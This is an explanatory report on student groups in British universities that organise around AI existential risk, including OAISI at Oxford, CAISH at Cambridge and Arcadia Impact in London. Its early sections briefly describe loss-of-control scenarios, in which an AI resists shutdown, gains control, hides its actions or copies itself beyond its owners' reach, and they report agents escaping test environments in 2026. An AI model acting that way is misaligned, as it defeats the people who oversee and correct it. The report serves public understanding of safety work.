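# Student activism on AI existential risk in UK universities, and the organisations that support it

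## What the students fear and why they organise

Since about 2022, students at Oxford, Cambridge, University College London and other British universities have formed groups because they worry that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People in the field call this AI existential risk. They use the broader term AI catastrophic risk for all very large harms from AI, including those humanity would survive. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to prevent such harms, and many of the groups have the phrase in their names. Most of the groups teach, recruit and run research projects. A smaller, newer strand protests and lobbies for a halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

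### The argument

The worry begins with AI companies' attempts to build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work. They have succeeded on a growing number of tasks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes this remark and also describes the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a stronger version of itself, that version helps to build the next, and people can no longer follow what is happening.

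Developers cannot yet reliably set an AI system's goals. If they could, greater capability would worry few people. Engineers train a modern AI model on examples and feedback rather than writing rules for its behaviour, then test it to find out how it behaves. These tests are also weak. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, the Oxford academics Osborne and Barez (2026) describe an urgent need for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI.

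Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, explains the danger through subgoals, the intermediate steps a system works out for itself to reach a goal people gave it. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) recounts his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that getting rid of people is the best method. A really smart one would understand that its makers wanted less carbon dioxide for people's sake. Hinton takes limited comfort from this, because he thinks present systems mainly pursue the goal rather than human well-being. Almost any goal also gives a system a reason to keep itself running and to gain control, since it can achieve nothing once switched off.

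Many people object at this point that a machine has no desires. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields medallist Gowers (2026) recounts making roughly that objection in January 2025, in a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI extinction. He now considers his arguments from that time to be among those that occur to everyone first and have well-established replies. Hinton's example illustrates one such reply, that a system needs only to pursue a goal effectively to be dangerous, whatever goes on inside it.

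Competition can also discourage caution, because a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. Governments reason about each other in much the same way. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, as Sinha reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and Ma reports that OpenAI and SpaceX have backed Anthropic's calls for a slower pace. But a joint slowdown needs terms that let each company check whether the others are complying.

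Engineers normally learn from accidents, but they might not get a second chance with an AI system that had copied itself beyond its owners' reach or taken over the machinery that people depend on. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

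Loss of control is one of two routes to catastrophe that Scribner describes. In the other, people stay in control of powerful AI and use it to make biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Scribner cites, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Debate about how soon that might happen grew in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments.

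### How likely the danger is

Estimates of the "probability of doom" are nicknamed p(doom). Scribner lists several, and *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) discusses their value.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade | Harford |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Doom from AI | Scribner |
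| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Doom from AI | Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | Doom from AI | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No figure | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Scribner |

These numbers are personal judgements, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", and told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", although nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

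The people in the table are also estimating different things. Hubinger's figure is for extinction. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and that his figure applies if proper safeguards are lacking. Amodei's range is for a catastrophic outcome, which humanity might survive. A survey of experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, also covers catastrophic harm rather than extinction specifically. The experts put the chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 per cent, a high figure, if business continues on its present path.

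Harford describes a project with much lower forecasts, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and uses AI systems as the forecasters. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. Their figures for extinction cannot be higher, because extinction would also kill a billion people. Hubinger's estimate is more than double their 2050 figure, for a worse event in a shorter time. The project's designers hope that smaller, observable AI disasters will show over the years whose judgement is better, but students have to choose degrees and first jobs before the results are known.

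Many who find the argument compelling do not try to settle how likely extinction is. Gowers sets out the reasoning when he explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Suppose their work lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With a little over eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is 0.001 × 8 billion, or more than eight million. The multiplication is correct, but the 0.1 is uncertain, because nobody knows whether an institute of mathematicians, let alone an undergraduate reading group, would lower the probability by that much, or even lower it rather than raise it.

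*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a feature in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine 34th Street Magazine, describes an undergraduate who reasoned the same way. Hazem Hassan, who runs a student club there, read that even sceptical forecasters gave a 7.6 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than half of humanity or leave the world deeply miserable, which he converted to one in 13. He reasoned that changing career would be worth it if he could help make the chance one in 13.1.

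### The sceptics

One group of critics accepts that AI will transform society but disputes how quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and a more capable model does not shorten them by itself. Two of the three made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and compared AI with electricity and the internet.

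They also doubt that AI is close to improving itself without limit. They say AI does very well on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but a "growing chasm" separates this from its performance on open-ended work. In the first results from their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. The group plans to repeat the tests as models improve, which is wise because such results go out of date quickly.

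Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest against forecasts that powerful models will transform the world within a few years. It is weaker against the danger of an AI agent breaking into other people's computers, because that harm doesn't depend on organisations adopting the agent. For such dangers, they want a broad set of defences, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected of them. They complain that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its belief in an all-powerful superintelligence and so put most of their effort into slowing capabilities down. A student who agreed with them could still do plenty about AI risk, but would probably not join a march calling for a halt to AI development.

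Other critics ask who benefits from talk of extinction. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter work at the Oxford Internet Institute, in the same university as some of the most active students. *No need to wait for the future* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023) warned readers against science fiction "dressed up as science" and asked them to attend to today's problems. By October 2026, AI companies were themselves warning of extinction. *AI's existential crisis* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026) argues that the public funds and fuels the technology and should demand more from its makers than promises of economic growth.

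The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the industry has imposed the extinction story. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts tobacco companies, which sowed doubt about present dangers, with AI companies, which flood the debate with future ones. The suspicion is reasonable for company statements, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. It explains less about people such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and warned of growing danger. Nor does a motive to exaggerate make a claim false.

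A simpler complaint is about the quality of the evidence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI existential risk and found a fragmented literature with many bold claims, often unsupported. Much technical work on AI safety appears outside journals, so their review misses some of the best of it. Even so, students who come to the subject through academic papers will find few settled results among the many confident claims.

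### Effective altruism, Oxford and Cambridge

The argument reached British students largely through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its supporters compare causes by how much good each dollar does. Hassan gives new members of his club a standard example: in 2013, training one guide dog in the United States cost about $40,000, while an operation in Africa for trachoma, an eye disease, cost less than $20, so the price of one dog could save 2,000 people from blindness. The movement's philosophical root is Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin a coat to pull a drowning child from a pond should also give money to save starving children far away.

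Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, extends this concern to future generations. If humanity survives, the people still to be born could vastly outnumber those alive now, and extinction would prevent all of them from living. On this view, global poverty is "a rounding error", the philosopher Brian Berkey told 34th Street Magazine. Berkey, an effective altruist himself, does not accept the premise and sees strong arguments for improving the lives of people who exist over creating new ones. According to the magazine, preventing extinction by AI now takes the largest share of the movement's effort.

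A student can reject longtermism and still be afraid of AI. The eight million lives in Gowers's calculation are those of people alive today, and Hubinger's decade would end before a current first-year turned thirty. As the estimated dates have moved closer, the argument for concern has come to depend less on future generations.

Much of the early thinking took place in Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, and his thought experiment about an all-powerful machine that turns everything, including living beings, into paperclips became the field's most famous illustration. The university closed the institute in 2024, after years of friction with the Faculty of Philosophy. The charity 80,000 Hours, which began in Oxford in 2011 and is named after roughly the number of hours in a working life, turned the ideas into career advice. It urged students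 to treat their choice of career as their largest chance to do good, and it came to rank AI risk as the most pressing problem they could work on.

Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had a broader scope. Its researchers study volcanoes and nuclear winter as well as AI, according to the University of Cambridge's news pages. Its executive director explained AI risk to general readers in Vision's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), four years before the present wave of student groups. In both cities, unlike at most other British universities, interested undergraduates could hear the arguments from the people who had developed them and meet graduates who did the work for a living.

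### Student societies and the two kinds of activism

A British student society is a lightweight and rather fragile organisation. At most universities the students' union registers a society if it has a constitution, a minimum number of members and an elected committee. At Oxford the university's proctors do this. Registration typically brings free rooms, a stall at the freshers' fair and perhaps a small grant. The committee usually changes every year, so a president hands over the job having just learned it, and one bad handover can end the society. Societies also have little time during the year. Oxford and Cambridge teach in three eight-week terms, and exams take up most of the summer term. Other universities have only a few weeks more.

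Students who accept the argument have organised in two ways. The more common is field-building, which means using courses, mentoring, events and grants to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem. It follows from the belief that AI safety lacks people more than money. An American student told 34th Street Magazine that a summer programme in 2022 had taught him there were around 100 AI safety researchers in the world, compared with thousands of people making AI more capable. If a lack of people is the problem, a student does more by persuading two friends to join the field than by joining it alone. Some recruits dislike being treated as a means to this end. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, gave up the post because, she said, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt."

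Public campaigners argue that more researchers will not help if competition between companies and countries leaves the companies no time to use what the researchers find. They therefore ask governments for a pause, a halt to the development of more powerful AI until developers meet agreed safety conditions. Some researchers partly agree. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the new institute, expects an international treaty to slow AI development to do far more for safety than the mathematics, at least in the short term. Others who fear the technology want something milder than a pause. Hinton told the *Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised sensational voices of 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

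An ordinary student society is better suited to field-building than to campaigning. An eight-week reading course fits an Oxford term exactly, and a new committee can reuse last year's syllabus, whereas a campaign has to respond to events that can happen at any time of year. Most students' unions in England are also charities, and charity law limits what they may spend on political causes that do not concern students as students. A student who wants to campaign for a pause therefore has good reason to do so through a national organisation.

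## The groups at Oxford and Cambridge

The AI safety groups at Oxford and Cambridge both began in 2022 and have since taken on paid staff, which is unusual for a student society. Oxford's group started as a branch of a larger student society, and students did most of the work of running it until 2025. The Cambridge group had a full-time organiser in its first year and worked from an office that grew out of the city's effective altruism group.

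### Oxford: from OxAI to OAISI

In January 2022 some Oxford students started a group for technical AI safety, meaning the scientific and engineering side of the field rather than law and policy. They launched it within OxAI, a general society for people interested in AI, rather than within an effective altruism group. The organisers thought this worked well, because events for people interested in AI, which drew up to 73 at a time, reached many more technical students than earlier outreach to people interested in effective altruism. They also found it surprisingly easy to interest students in the subject without appealing to longtermism.

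OxAI had a much broader purpose. In what appears to be its listing with Oxford SU, the students' union, the society describes its mission as ensuring that AI "works for the benefit of everyone" and that anyone can learn about it. It also wants to drive innovation, a goal somewhat at odds with its members' fears about where innovation is heading.

The new group was named OxAI Safety Hub, and it had few counterparts anywhere. *AI Safety University Groups*, a 2022 appeal for more of them, identified only 16 groups with a substantial AI safety programme, a count raised to about 30 that November. It also reports that full-time staff who had already graduated were helping both OxAI Safety Hub and Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge). Although OxAI Safety Hub was the most student-like of these groups, it also received a small grant from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, while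 it was new.

*Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* is an unusually frank account by someone who led the Oxford group for a year. The group had set out to attract clever technical students who wanted to do research, and it succeeded. As a result, when it needed a new leader, its members found research more interesting than organising, and higher in status. The writer took over because it felt as though no one else would.

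Fellow students were happy to take charge of projects they liked, and often ran them extremely well. But nobody was keen to put up posters, keep attendance lists or write to the university, so those tasks tended to fall to the organiser, who felt awkward about giving orders to friends. The group mostly reused the previous year's plan, because that was easier and the writer assumed that smarter people had already worked it out. The handover to the next organiser went very well, which the writer puts down to luck. The writer admits that others on the team might disagree with this account, but problems like these would give a group good reason to want an employee.

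By 2024 the students were working as OxAI's Safety and Governance team. Governance here means the laws, company rules and international agreements that control how people build and use AI. That summer the team left OxAI and became the independent Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI, which members pronounce "oh-ay-see"). OAISI's *About Us* says the organisation exists because Oxford's AI safety community would benefit from a group specifically for research and education in the subject, and because the university has many very capable people who have not yet come across AI safety or do not work on it.

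OAISI's main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It has two aims. The first is to help people in Oxford who already work on AI safety get more done and have more and better conversations and projects. The second is to introduce new people, "primarily Oxford students", to the field and help them build their skills. It runs programmes in governance as well as technical work, a wider scope than the group had in 2022.

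OAISI at first wrote that the community would benefit from such an organisation "particularly at the undergraduate level", but it had dropped the phrase by early 2026. It may only have been tidying the text, but by then it was doing a good deal for people well past their first degree. In 2025, for example, it held a technical roundtable on Monday evenings, where researchers discussed new developments over dinner.

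All the members of OAISI's committee in 2024–25 were students. OAISI's *Current members* lists a president, Rohan Selva-Radov, a second-year undergraduate in philosophy, politics and economics, and four others, ranging from a first-year undergraduate to a doctoral student. The two co-founders, who according to OAISI had handled strategy and operations, had already stepped back. One of them, Nick Marsh, was on leave from his degree to work with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, and stayed on as an adviser. Several of the committee members had also done professional work in AI safety. Selva-Radov was working on AI safety investments at Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit grantmaker, and the first-year had done contract work for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models.

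In June 2025 OAISI advertised for its "first employee". The advertisement, *Operations manager*, describes a full-time job managing finances and daily operations, coordinating fellowships and events, and handling publicity. Much of this was the work that had worn out the former organiser. The employee would work closely with the leadership committee and could call on a worldwide network of people who had run similar groups.

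OAISI's listed executive committee for 2025–26 included a programme manager, Juliana Eberschlag, who had studied philosophy at Queen's University in Canada. The president was James Lester, a master's student in economics who had sat on the previous committee. One of the other members had just graduated, another was working on his doctorate, and Selva-Radov had become an adviser. OAISI also invited applications for a second, general committee for people who wanted to help hands-on. OAISI's *Get Involved!* directs newcomers to the programme manager by default, so the first person many students meet is now a member of staff.

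OAISI is connected to university departments mostly through its members and the rooms it uses. In 2025 it held project evenings in the Department of Computer Science on Thursdays during term, with pizza and a list of suggested projects, and it planned to resume them that autumn. The doctoral student on its committee is in the same department. These links are useful, but they do not mean that a department sponsors the group or oversees its decisions.

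### Cambridge: CAISH and the Meridian office

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) was founded in September 2022, according to *Cambridge AI Safety Hub is looking for full or part time* (Erlebach, 2023). Hannah Erlebach, who had been its only full-time organiser, wrote the notice to find a successor. She does not say whether she founded the group alone or with others. In its first year, CAISH ran introductory reading groups, a supervised group research programme and two machine-learning bootcamps. Erlebach expected the group to grow, partly because of Cambridge's concentration of AI safety researchers, especially in David Krueger's laboratory.

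Her notice also shows that CAISH filled its top job through an open call and a funder's decision, with no mention of an election. Anyone who wanted to take over, alone or with others, had to apply by 21 July for an Open Philanthropy fellowship for university organisers. They could expect a decision by early August and would start in September.

CAISH is connected to the older effective altruism group through a company and a building. The company, which has no shareholders, began in September 2021 as Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC. Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* gives its present name, Meridian Impact CIC. A community interest company (CIC) is a limited company that must work for the benefit of a community and cannot simply hand its assets to the people who run it.

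Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that the company moved its registered office from Anglesey, in Wales, to 53–54 Sidney Street in central Cambridge in March 2023. Robert Harling became a director that June, and the company took its new name in May 2024. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee*, which dates from about 2023–24, describes Harling as a former community manager of EA Cambridge who had become director of the Meridian Office, a shared workspace, and who still helped the student group.

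EA Cambridge continued as a separate group from CAISH, with its own committee, and used Meridian for events and coworking. The two now seem to be independent groups that share Meridian as a host. Meridian Impact's entry at Companies House does not mention CAISH, but a July 2025 job advert, *Join Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Leadership* (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025), described CAISH as "housed under Meridian Cambridge" and gave applicants a Meridian email address. Meridian Impact very probably employs CAISH's staff, although neither organisation states this explicitly.

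Meridian is now a workplace as well as a venue for student meetings. The same advert offers a desk among more than 100 researchers, technologists and founders who work on AI safety, biosecurity (preventing dangerous disease outbreaks, deliberate or accidental) and related problems. Meridian Cambridge's *Visiting Researcher* offers residencies of three to 12 months, with workspace and help managing the research. Braithwaite (2026), who left medicine for an operations job at Meridian and co-founded the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in 2023, reports that at least four people in her field now work there every day.

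Meridian Cambridge's events calendar for autumn 2025 lists CAISH's weekly socials as Meridian events, while EA Cambridge runs its socials and working sessions under its own name. Meridian also ran a course on language models and AI agents in a lecture room of the university's Engineering Department, and providing rooms is the university's most visible contribution, as it is at Oxford.

CAISH's staff has grown. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *CAISH Full-Time Leadership* (2025), a job application form from early that year, mentions two full-time staff and advertises a third post at roughly £45,000 to £56,000 a year. The July advert offered a programme manager £50,000 to £56,000, plus a pension, lunches and a budget for travel and training. CAISH could sponsor a visa for either post. Both salaries are more than double the standard stipend of a British doctoral student.

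Students still have a formal place in CAISH. Cambridge SU, the students' union, lists it among its societies, and a student committee works alongside the staff. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026), published by ERA, a Cambridge research fellowship, includes a biography of an engineering student who ran that committee for a couple of years. CAISH may have a committee partly because it is registered with the union. It is not publicly clear which decisions the committee makes and which it leaves to the staff.

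Newcomers can go to CAISH's socials and apply for its courses, but membership is a further step. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Membership Application* asks for good knowledge of AI safety, such as an applicant would have after finishing the group's introductory course. In return, members get:

- regular meetings to discuss research papers, with guests who have included Krueger, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour;
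- priority for desk space in the office;
- priority for a weekend workshop each winter, and for research programmes and bootcamps;
- introductions to former members, some of whom work at AI companies, research institutes and the British government's own AI safety institute.

CAISH membership is closer to admission to a research community than to joining an ordinary student society, where students pay a few pounds at the freshers' fair and go on a mailing list. Membership is most useful to people about to look for a job in the field.

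### How the two differ

| | OAISI, Oxford | CAISH, Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | January 2022 within OxAI; independent since summer 2024 | September 2022 |
| Legal form | Not publicly clear; describes itself as a society and as an independent organisation | Lists itself with the students' union and operates under Meridian, whose company is a CIC |
| Staff | None on the 2024–25 committee; a programme manager in 2025–26 | One full-time organiser in 2022–23; two full-time staff by early 2025, with a third post open |
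| Role of students | A student president heads the executive committee | A student committee works beside the staff |
| Premises | An office it has not named in public, and evenings in the Computer Science department | The Meridian office on Sidney Street |
| Who takes part | Mainly Oxford students, with researchers at some events | Students, researchers and professionals; full members apply |

A group's legal form determines who is responsible when something goes wrong. Under English law an unincorporated club is not a legal person, so it cannot employ anyone in its own name. If OAISI is such a club, either its committee members sign the programme manager's contract and carry the liability, or another organisation employs the manager on its behalf. OAISI may instead have set up its own company or charity. CAISH has an incorporated body it can use, which makes payroll, visas and a lease much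 easier to handle.

The premises are more alike than they appear in the table. In the advert for its first employee, OAISI offered free weekday lunches, use of an office gym, and seminars and games nights in the building. A student society is unlikely to have its own gym, so OAISI presumably shares the building with a larger organisation, much as CAISH does. One drawback of Meridian for students is that its office was on the second floor and had no lift in early 2025.

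CAISH also recruits from outside the University of Cambridge. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety Fast Track* (2025), the application form for one of its courses, invites professionals and students from around London as well as members of the university. The Oxford Mathematical Institute has passed on CAISH's invitation to Oxford students to join MARS, its mentoring programme for new researchers, with an in-person week to be held in Oxford. OAISI's recruitment is more focused on a single university.

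Oxford copes with the yearly turnover that ends many student societies through overlap. Four of the five committee members of 2024–25 were still there in some role a year later, and the outgoing president stayed to advise the new one. Lester also brought experience from being president of EA Cambridge as an undergraduate. Graduate students help because a doctorate lasts three or four years, long enough to span several presidencies. However, Lester's master's course and Selva-Radov's degree would both normally end in the summer of 2026, and the next president would then depend heavily on the programme manager and whoever else remained.

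Paying organisers does not seem to have solved the problem of turnover at Cambridge. Erlebach left within a year. CAISH advertised a post in early 2025 that ran from March to August, with a strong chance of another academic year, and one in July for six to 12 months, which it intended to renew if the work went well. A full-time organiser on those terms could leave as quickly as a student president. The office, the company and the network of former members remain when an organiser leaves, and a new one can use them immediately.

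Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs* records a grant that pays for CAISH's staff as well as its events. A group with two or three salaries to pay would have to lay people off if a large grant ended, whereas an unfunded society could keep meeting in a college common room.

### Student groups or professional bodies?

Whether a group is a student society depends more on who makes its decisions than on whether it employs staff. The debating unions at both universities employ people to look after their buildings and accounts, but students still run them by electing the officers, who set the direction.

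OAISI fairly comfortably qualifies as a student group. Students founded it, a student was president in both years, and it hired an employee to work with an existing committee. It recruits primarily students, and its calendar follows the Oxford term. However, there are reasons for doubt. The programme manager sits on the executive committee rather than under it, and one of the other members had already graduated. Members join the general committee by application rather than election, and OAISI has not published how it chooses its president. In spring 2026 OAISI described itself as "a community of students and researchers", which is accurate but does not settle whether it is a student group.

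The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) is harder to classify. Its union listing, student committee and courses for Cambridge students support calling it a student group, and the effective altruism movement's online forum lists it under university groups. But it is also open to non-students, so undergraduates can argue about papers with professional researchers, which they would seldom get to do in a society made up only of students.

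The evidence that CAISH is run by professionals is stronger. The form from early 2025 advertises a place on the "leadership team", whose members are employees. In July CAISH introduced itself to applicants as a small organisation "building a community of researchers", and the new manager would help decide where "talent, money, and time" should go as Meridian grew. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Mission* describes getting more people to do technical research "and doing it ourselves", and includes full-time researchers among the members. In each of these descriptions, professionals lead the organisation, and students are the people it serves and recruits from. CAISH is probably best described as a professional field-building organisation with a student society attached.

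This affects how far the growth of such groups reflects student opinion. When a society that students run in their spare time doubles its programme, more students must have cared enough to do the work, whereas a new post at CAISH mainly shows that a funder was willing to pay for it. The students who give up their evenings for CAISH's courses are no less sincere because of this funding, but attendance is a better guide to their interest than the number of staff.

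## Groups in London and at other universities

University College London (UCL), Imperial College London, King's College London and the London School of Economics (LSE) together have more than twice as many students as Oxford and Cambridge combined, but none of the four seems to have an AI safety society comparable to the groups in those two cities. Their students who worry about AI catastrophe have usually met through an effective altruism group, and one charity has supported the groups at all four. Outside London, students at several universities have started their own AI safety groups, often with only one or two organisers and a borrowed syllabus.

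### One charity for four universities

The charity, Arcadia Impact, worked for over a year as the London EA Hub (LEAH) before taking its present name around January 2024. Joe Hardie, one of its two directors, had started an effective altruism group as a student at Sussex. In an interview with Gergő Gaspar, who writes a blog about field-building, Hardie said that he and his colleagues saw a big gap in London, given its many talented students. They won initial funding from Open Philanthropy and became a formal organisation a few months later. They also helped turn an office started by UCL's effective altruism group into a shared workspace.

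When Arcadia announced its new name, it was mentoring the student organisers at all four universities, encouraging their groups to work together and running events such as retreats. It said it chose the universities for their size and quality. All four ranked in the world's top 50, and together they had over 114,000 students. London also had a large network of professionals in the effective altruism movement whom students could meet. The groups had lacked "consistent organiser capacity", meaning people with enough time, year after year, to run them.

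Sharing staff is a sensible response to that problem. One employee can help four committees through the yearly handovers that end many small societies, and the groups can together fill a retreat that none could fill alone. It helps that UCL, King's and LSE are within about half an hour's walk of Arcadia's registered address in Hatton Garden, though Imperial is across town in South Kensington.

The groups could reach 114,000 students, but they reached far fewer. In Arcadia's first year or so, a little over 200 people applied to the reading groups, or about two for every thousand students. The groups also covered the movement's other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, so presumably fewer came because of AI.

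Arcadia ran a project specifically on AI, called Safe AI London. It held in-person reading groups, some based on courses by BlueDot Impact, whose AI safety syllabuses many student groups use. By the time of Hardie's interview, probably in 2025, the project had shrunk to little more than a website and a newsletter because the staff had been busy with other projects. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory on AISafety.com, listed it as inactive in March 2026. Hardie said Arcadia would love to support AI safety societies at London universities, or even smaller events that students wanted to run, which suggests that there were few such societies.

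### What Arcadia offers students in 2026

Arcadia now does much more for people who already have jobs. Hardie attributes this to ChatGPT, which made AI's abilities obvious to many experienced professionals and led more of them to look for ways to help. He said Arcadia had expanded its work rather than moved away from students, but only one of the seven full-time staff he listed supported student groups, and that person also ran a research programme. Another worked on the Orion AI Governance Initiative, which prepares students for careers in AI policy.

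The charity registered on 27 February 2025, according to *Arcadia Impact*, its entry in the Charity Commission's register. Its formal purposes are broad enough for either audience. They include educating the public about catastrophic and global risks, particularly those from AI, and providing free or cheap workspace to charities and other non-profits.

By February 2026 most of the student work had a new name, Impact First. Arcadia Impact describes it as support for "exceptional students and early-career professionals in London" through events, programmes, careers advice and partnerships. Impact First also runs the shared workspace formerly called LEAH. The description does not mention the four university groups. Arcadia may still mentor their organisers through its partnerships, but it is not publicly clear which groups receive this help in 2026, or how much.

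Individual students have clearer options, such as Arcadia's Impact Research Groups, in which small teams spend eight weeks on a research question with an experienced mentor. Technical AI safety and AI governance are two of the five subjects, and the best project wins £2,000. About 40 people took part in the round before Hardie's interview. Students at any London university can apply without belonging to a society, so Arcadia can reach them even where the local group has lapsed. But the students who take part do not form a committee that will run the programme again the next year.

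The rest of Arcadia Impact's work is mostly for older or more experienced people. Its AI Governance Taskforce, an unpaid research fellowship taking eight hours a week, ran entirely online from June to August 2026 and had no particular connection with London or its universities.

### The London Initiative for Safe AI

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a shared workspace for AI safety organisations, including Apollo Research, as well as training programmes and independent researchers. After the 2024 announcement, a reader asked Arcadia whether to recommend Arcadia or LISA to a friend. Arcadia replied that its own events were for students and young professionals who had not yet come across the arguments about AI safety, while LISA focused on people already doing relevant research. At that point the two had no official connection and had never worked together on a project.

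They have since grown closer, and participants in LASR Labs, Arcadia's full-time research programme, now work from LISA's office. According to Hardie, however, LISA's workspace was larger and gave many of its desks to people on programmes, whereas Arcadia tried to keep its space cheaper and mostly housed people who worked alone or in small teams, on animal welfare and global health as well as AI. A first-year student curious about AI risk would do better to start with Arcadia, and might have a reason to work at LISA a few years later.

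### The general AI societies

A student looking for an AI society at a London freshers' fair will probably find one focused on skills and careers. The UCL AI Society offers tutorials, hackathons, meetings with recruiters and help with CVs. Its student research division covers healthcare, human-centred AI, embodied AI such as robots, and the computational foundations of AI. The society quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying at one of its partner events that "AI has a society now." With UCL's Business Society, it advertised a November 2026 talk by the chief AI officer of the advertising company WPP.

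The society supports the "safe and ethical use of AI" and discusses the technology's limitations and effects on people. This aim mostly concerns how people should use AI, whereas the groups in Oxford and Cambridge worry about systems that nobody can control. None of the society's four research areas is about catastrophic risk.

UCL does not appear to have a separate student society for AI safety. The nearest thing has been its effective altruism group, for which AI is one cause among several. A debate at UCL in February 2024 on whether AI is an existential threat to humanity still drew about 130 people, according to its Luma booking page, *AI Safety Debate*, though such counts often include people who booked but did not attend. The speakers for the motion were Chris Watkins, a computer scientist at Royal Holloway, and Reuben Adams, a UCL doctoral student who hosts a podcast about AI. The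 booking page names two hosts but no society, so the debate is weak evidence that UCL has a group that meets regularly.

Imperial and King's both have AI societies, but neither university seems to have a separate AI safety society. Watts, in *Perfect forum*, describes Imperial's AI Society as a place to meet entrepreneurs and engineers and to learn how AI will change work and education. Imperial College Union's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gave the society's membership as 683 in about mid-2025, more than three times the number who applied to the effective altruism reading groups at all four universities in Arcadia's first year, although joining a society takes much less effort than applying for a course. The King's AI Society, which charges £7 or £15 to join, holds competitions in writing instructions for AI models and arranges consulting projects with start-ups. It is not known whether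 LSE has an AI safety society. Its LSESU Machine Learning Society was teaching students to code and finding them industry projects in 2018–19.

### Students for AI and the years before ChatGPT

These societies follow earlier student organising around AI. Imperial's Machine Learning Society helped to launch Students for AI, probably in 2018, as a non-profit linking student societies at Imperial, Oxford, UCL and LSE. According to Tan's *Coordinating the AI Gold Rush*, it aimed to meet growing demand for AI education by sharing teaching materials, talks and funding between universities. Students would practise on projects such as analysing company performance or building software for medical images.

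It held its first careers fair on 25 June on the Queen's Lawn at Imperial, where about 300 people met representatives of 20 AI-related companies and organisations. The organisers promised a quarter of the profits to students in financial hardship and another quarter to a homelessness charity. They expressed their social concern by sharing the benefits of AI and giving money away, and showed no sign of wanting to slow the technology down.

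The students who founded the Machine Learning Society at Imperial thought the worry about dangerous AI was mistaken. When the society began, they told Cannon, in *Students launch Machine Learning Society at Imperial*, that they wanted AI to have a positive impact and planned events on ethics and diversity. One of them, Harry Berg, added that AI does not spontaneously turn malevolent and is "something which simply maximises a utility function", meaning a score that a system tries to make as high as possible. Berg meant this to reassure people, but the students who organise around AI existential risk would agree with his description and find it alarming, for the reason that Hinton's carbon dioxide example illustrates.

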